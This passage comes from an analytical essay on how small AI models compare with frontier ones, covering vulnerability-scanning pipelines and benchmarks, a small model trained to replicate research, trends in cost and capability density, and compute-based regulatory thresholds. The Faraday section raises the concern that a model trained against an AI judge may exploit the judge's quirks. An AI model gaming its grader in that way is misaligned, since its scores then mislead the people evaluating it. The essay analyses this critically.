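False alarms were the more lasting problem. clearbluejar read all 30 of Gemma's surviving findings against the code, and only one was a real defect. An extra stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. It also kept the known flaw in all five trials, although clearbluejar had to add that finding by hand because the original run had missed it. clearbluejar doesn't say whether the one real defect was among Gemma's 5 remaining findings.

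All this cost about $12, and it is good evidence that a better pipeline can make a small model's output much more usable. SonicWall's *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale* describes a working system built on the same idea. The system has nine stages, starting with one cheap call per file and ending with slow checks of individual findings.

### AISLE's confirmed findings

AISLE's stronger reply is its public record. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts more than 200 flaws that the company has found and that have public identifiers. The direct comparisons with Anthropic are these:

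- **FreeBSD:** Each company has three credited flaws from the same release cycle. AISLE found its three after Anthropic had finished its own work there.
- **OpenSSL:** AISLE found 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed over three releases. In the April 2026 release it has credit for five and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had also reported, 63 days earlier.
- **curl:** A Mythos scan of this file-transfer tool produced five reports, of which one was a real, low-severity flaw. Fort later added in a forum comment that AISLE had since received credit for six new ones.

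Fort limits the claim to finding and fixing flaws. AISLE hasn't tested whether small models can build working attacks, and Fort accepts that this may need a model like Mythos.

The record is good evidence that AISLE's system finds real flaws in heavily examined software, and that Mythos missed some. It doesn't show how much the model contributed compared with the pipeline or AISLE's staff. The company uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, and rarely says which one found which flaw, so the record is little evidence about small models in particular. It also doesn't show how many false findings people threw out before reporting the real ones. Effort differed as well, since AISLE had worked on curl for eight months and the Mythos result came from one scan. A second search will often find flaws the first one missed, whichever system goes second.

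### Mythos in a competitor's benchmark

In August 2026 Semgrep tested Mythos on a fixed set of 275 suspected access-control flaws in four codebases, of which human reviewers had judged 144 to be real (*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, 2026). Mythos found 20 of the real flaws (13.9% recall), and 80.0% of its reports were correct (precision). Semgrep says GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, did better on both measures, with 16.0% recall and 82.6% precision, at $4.29 a run.

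Semgrep's cost figures don't support GLM 5.2's win on recall. At $0.23 per real flaw found, GLM 5.2's total cost of $4.29 implies about 19 flaws, one fewer than Mythos found. A recall of 16.0% would fit 19 flaws out of 119, so Semgrep seems to have used a smaller total number of flaws for GLM 5.2 than for Mythos. Semgrep also acknowledges that it used different scoring methods for the two. Mythos ran only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many other kinds of flaw.

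Semgrep's more useful result comes from running GPT-5.6 Sol in three pipelines, including its own product. The model's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across the pipelines, more than it differed between any two models in the benchmark. Semgrep and AISLE, which both sell such systems, disagree about a good deal but agree that the system matters more than the model.

### Faraday and the replication of research

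Inherent, a company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, trained Faraday, a small model with 27 billion parameters, to reproduce published results. The company reports that Faraday does this better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*).

Each task starts from a paper with one results figure blacked out. The model has an hour and one-seventh of an H200 processor to rerun the experiment and produce the figure. If the original experiment is too large, the model should run a faithful smaller version. The researchers made 310 tasks from 100 papers. They trained Qwen3.6-27B by reinforcement learning on 242 tasks from machine learning and kept 68 from other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting, for testing.

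Faraday can hand work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, which by one estimate has about 5 trillion parameters. It was compared with GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, both at very high effort settings. All of them had the same materials, time and processor, but only Faraday had a second agent to direct. The comparison also didn't equalise tokens or cost.

Faraday scored higher than both GPT-5.5 and Claude 60% of the time on the 68 test tasks. Its average score was 8% higher than GPT-5.5's and 6% higher than Claude's. The paper also reports a 73% success rate on the machine-learning tasks, but Faraday had trained on those.

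A small model has to be trained to direct a larger one before it helps. Untrained Qwen3.6-27B, with the same tools and the same access to GPT-5.5, scored lowest of all the agents tested. Su and colleagues found much the same with Orchestrator-8B. The larger model was necessary too. When the researchers trained a version without the coding agent, it scored worse even with twice the time per task, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

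Falck and colleagues also rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times in response to its results, which hardly improved its performance. They didn't test a large model in Faraday's place. Having Claude Opus 4.8 direct the same GPT-5.5 agent would show whether the small model is especially good at directing the agent or whether any model in that role would help.

### Who judged Faraday

A replication has no automatic checker, so GPT-5.5 graded every attempt against criteria that Claude Opus 4.7 had written for the task. The same kind of judge supplied the reward during Faraday's training, so Faraday had hundreds of rounds of practice at satisfying it, while its rivals had none.

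That would matter less if the judge closely matched human opinion. Falck and colleagues had experts rank six attempts at each of ten tasks and used Kendall's τ to measure agreement. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Two rankings without ties put a fraction (1 + τ) ÷ 2 of all pairs in the same order.

| | Kendall's τ | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human | 0.19 | 60% |
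| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the judge | 0.66 | 83% |

The researchers chose tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed, so the judge may match human opinion better on ordinary tasks. Even so, its scores are much more consistent with each other than with human opinion, and a model trained on them could learn the judge's peculiarities.

In a second study, experts compared Faraday's attempts with those of both rivals without knowing which was which. They ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 cases, well above the one in three expected by chance. But the researchers included only cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 ahead on a scale from 0 to 1. They say the study therefore can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

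Falck and colleagues call Faraday a more rigorous scientist than its rivals. Their examples support this, but they chose those examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads. In the judge's separate scores on the training tasks, Faraday led on the depth of its experiments and on reproducing the paper's claim, but only matched Claude on following the paper's method and on scientific integrity.

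Larger experiments give little further support. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight tasks, with one attempt each and up to eight hours and eight processors per task. If the two systems were equally good, Faraday would do at least this well 36% of the time.

No independent group appears to have tested Faraday yet. Inherent has an obvious interest in the result, as it has raised $50 million, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI*. The researchers asked authors from four of the papers to look at Faraday's work. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", but there was also a complaint that the chosen problem was probably too easy. The most useful next test would be a blind human ranking of attempts at randomly chosen tasks, which Falck and colleagues themselves recommend.

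## How the gap changes over time, and rules based on model size

AISLE could scan the whole FreeBSD kernel for less than $100 because OpenAI's cheapest model had become good enough to use. Research groups track this kind of progress by measuring the cost of reaching a given score, the number of parameters needed to reach it, or the delay before a small or open-weight model matches an earlier leading model. All three results depend heavily on the benchmark.

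### The cost of a given score

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. For five benchmarks in maths, science and games such as chess, Epoch found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of the original (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall.

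| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Maths | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| A score that a model has just reached for the first time | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows show why single examples can look dramatic. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, far above the average, but the comparison starts when the score was new and the cost of reaching it was falling fastest.

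Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.23-fold a year on the 2024 AIME. A 100-fold fall would take about 17 months at the first rate and nearly four years at the second. Both tests are competition maths, so the rate can vary widely even within a narrow subject.

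Prices can also fall without models getting smaller, since better chips, competition and thinner profit margins all reduce them. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, and one reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall comes from companies selling at a loss. Another reader pointed out that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking and human approval, which probably get cheaper more slowly. In the security scans, for example, clearbluejar paid about $12 for model calls but then had to check 30 findings against the code.

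### The parameters needed for a given score

The "densing law" measures size directly. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density in three steps:

1. They fit a curve that relates size to benchmark scores in a reference family of models.
2. They use the curve to find how many parameters a reference model would need to match the score of the model under test.
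3. They divide that number by the tested model's actual number of parameters.

An 8-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The law describes how the highest density so far, ρ, grows with the release date t:

ln ρ = At + B

A and B come from a fit to 29 open base models. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the fit implies that density doubles about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a 12-fold increase a year. The similarity to Epoch's 13-fold figure may be a coincidence, since one measures parameters and the other prices.

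Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure only relative density, and only through widely used benchmarks. These are the benchmarks most likely to be in training data. If a model has memorised some of the answers, its measured density will be too high.

The trend also gives a baseline for judging small models' wins on narrow tasks. With capability density doubling every 3.3 months, small models would take about 21 months to match a model 84 times their size. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B matched DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is 84 times larger, on MiniF2F about three months after the larger model came out. Counting only the 37 billion parameters that DeepSeek's prover uses for each token, the gap is 4.6-fold and would still take about seven months to close. The 8B model caught up sooner because Lin and colleagues trained it for one task, partly on the larger model's proofs, whereas the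 densing law describes base models before any such training.

Factual knowledge shows no such trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* fitted accuracy on factual questions to model size and release date, using 100 open-weight models released from September 2023 to June 2026. Ten times as many parameters added about 15 percentage points to accuracy. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by 15 points a year. It actually rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

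This agrees with the experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li found a roughly fixed storage capacity per parameter. Small models have become much better at reasoning with the facts they store, but a small model from 2026 doesn't store many more facts than one of the same size from 2023. Small models are therefore likely to keep improving on tasks like proof and competition maths, and to keep needing retrieval for tasks that depend on rare facts.

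### Months behind the leaders

A lag in months is easier to interpret. It is the time between the public release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a proprietary model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over long periods. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

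Other measurements give different lags. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of that index for security tasks.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
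|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch's index of security tasks | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |

The first two rows matter most for judging small models. The lag roughly doubles when developers can't see the questions, so contamination or training aimed at public tests probably inflates open-weight models' scores on those tests.

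None of these figures measures the effect of size, because the leading open-weight models are very large. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. For smaller models, the best evidence is an analysis that Epoch AI included among its main findings of 2025. In that analysis, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leaders by a year or less. The analysis used GPQA, the knowledge test MMLU, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

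"A year or less" may understate how far the small models lag if they have trained on questions like those in GPQA and MMLU. Tests on which the leaders already score close to the maximum can overstate the lag. If the leaders gain only a point a year, a model one point behind them counts as a year behind. Better consumer graphics cards also help to keep the lag short, since they let people run larger models at home.

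### A small model on a broad index

Small models still score low on broad indices. In December 2026, OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scored 11 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest score of any open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion active parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model* (2026). The model has 15 billion parameters and uses 2.77 billion for each token.

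MiniCPM5's score of 11 is strong for its size. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scored 6, although it uses about ten times as many parameters per token. But somewhat larger models already do better. K2 Horizon MoVA, with 36 billion parameters, scored 14, and Inkling 2 Mini, another open-weight model, had scored 20 in November. Raschka also gives Progress Index scores of 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the overall leader, and 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that index uses a different scale, so these scores can't be compared with MiniCPM5's.

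Artificial Analysis also describes knowledge as a relative strength of MiniCPM5. On AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers and penalises invented ones, MiniCPM5 scored −2, while the larger Qwen3.8 27B scored −6. It can still be true that models need more parameters to store more facts. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a model with 20 right and 22 wrong out of 100 scores −2, while a model with 30 right and 36 wrong scores −6. The second model gives more correct answers but scores lower because it guesses more often instead of declining to answer.

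A specialist can lead on its own task without moving a broad index, and its training can even lower the average. Training every layer of Qwen3-8B for chemistry added 40.4 points on molecule problems and cost 8.6 points on maths, code and other reasoning. Suppose an index averages ten tests, of which one is the molecule problems and the other nine respond like the out-of-domain tests. The specialist's score would change by

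(40.4 − 9 × 8.6) ÷ 10 = −3.7 points.

A user who has only molecule problems would still be right to choose the small specialised model. It is unclear how long that will remain true, because systems built on general models solved all of PutnamBench little more than a year after small trained provers led on it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on different benchmarks aren't comparable, so it's hard to tell whether one pipeline helps more than another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training computation to raise the score as much as the pipeline or extra training does. They reviewed tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods for choosing among answers, and training on generated data. Most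 of these techniques had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

A simple version of the calculation needs two models from one family. Let the larger one have used r times as much training computation and score s points more. If a pipeline adds g points to the smaller model, and each further multiplication of computation by r would add another s points, then

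compute-equivalent gain = r^(g ÷ s).

Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has about 8.75 times as many parameters as the 8B and trained on about as much text, so r is about 8.75. In OpenScholar's results, the 70B scored 3.0 points more than the 8B without retrieval, and the full pipeline raised the 8B's score by 7.5 points. The exponent is therefore 7.5/3.0, or 2.5, and the gain is 8.75^2.5, or more than 200-fold.

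But GPT-4o scored only 0.1 points more than the 70B without retrieval, so the assumption of steady improvement looks wrong here. Answers score higher on this test if they cite real papers, and no realistic amount of extra training would let a model reliably recall all of them. The compute-equivalent gain from a search tool therefore has no sensible value in such a case.

The unit also varies greatly between tasks. The table applies the formula to the two chemistry specialists of Tu and colleagues, using the difference between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B for r and s. A value below 1 means the training did as much damage as reducing the original computation would have.

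| | Molecule problems | General chemistry | Maths, code and other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers trained | about 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Selected layers trained | 10 | 1 | 1.3 |

The 10,000 figure is a wild extrapolation from a single fourfold step in size, and the two Qwen models may differ in more than computation. But the contrast within the first row is real. The same training had the same effect as a huge increase in computation on one task and as losing about three-quarters of it on others, so a single average would not describe either result.

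Newer estimates mostly track how the field as a whole changes. The densing law gives a rate in parameters and Epoch's study gives one in money, each averaged over a few benchmarks. Measured gains also depend on the scale of the experiment. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses techniques that help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A gain measured on an 8B model may therefore be quite wrong for a model trained with a hundred times the computation, or vice versa.

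### Thresholds in training computation

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about how they manage risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says this approach has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

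Small models fall far below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train, which is about a sixth of the EU's threshold and a sixtieth of California's. A dense model trained on the same 36 trillion tokens would cross the EU's threshold at about 46 billion parameters and California's at about 460 billion. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below both thresholds, because so few of its parameters are active for each token.

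Training after pre-training hardly changes these totals. DeepSeek's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for V3 took about 0.2% as many processor hours as pre-training. The EU's law also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which would raise the total for a small model distilled from a large one. Neither threshold counts the computation used to answer questions, so a system like ZAYA1-8B can use 5.5 million tokens on a problem without moving closer to either one.

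The case against training-computation thresholds is that a small system can be among the best at a dangerous task. GPT-OSS-20b, with 3.6 billion active parameters, would need more than 460 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁵ operations. In AISLE's scanner, it found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs. Anyone can download the model and build a better pipeline around it without adding to the training computation on which the thresholds are based.

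Defenders can reply that the thresholds are first filters for broad capability. A developer can estimate training computation before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet, and a regulator can't examine every model on the internet. More computation tends to make a model better at many things, including dangerous ones nobody has thought to test for. A model that is excellent at Lean proofs and mediocre elsewhere poses few of the risks these laws address. Some small systems also get their ability from a large model that the rules may already cover, as Orchestrator-8B does when it calls GPT-5. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence shows comparable capability or impact.

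That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about small specialists, except in hazardous fields such as hacking, where a narrow skill is enough to do harm. It works less well against recent figures from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion, adds that Anthropic has since confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

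These are broadly capable models, the kind that a first filter should catch, but they fall below California's line. The writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), reports that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ model either, though the company expected later models to be much bigger, and some probably were. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a covered developer in California, but the law's duties to report on each new frontier model wouldn't apply to its models below the line.

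Models below a fixed threshold also become more capable each year. If the computation needed for a given broad ability fell threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but at 10²⁴ it would cover Qwen3-8B and many small developers' models that pose little risk. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models, which would weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

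Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but stresses that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Loss would at least reflect better training in a base model that used little computation. For small specialists, it would be an even poorer guide than computation, because nearly everything that distinguishes them from their base models comes after pre-training.

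California may come to rely less on a size threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, published by the Governor of California in November 2026, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. Testing could catch a dangerous small model that a computation threshold misses, if testers give the model the tools, attempts and budget that a determined user would.
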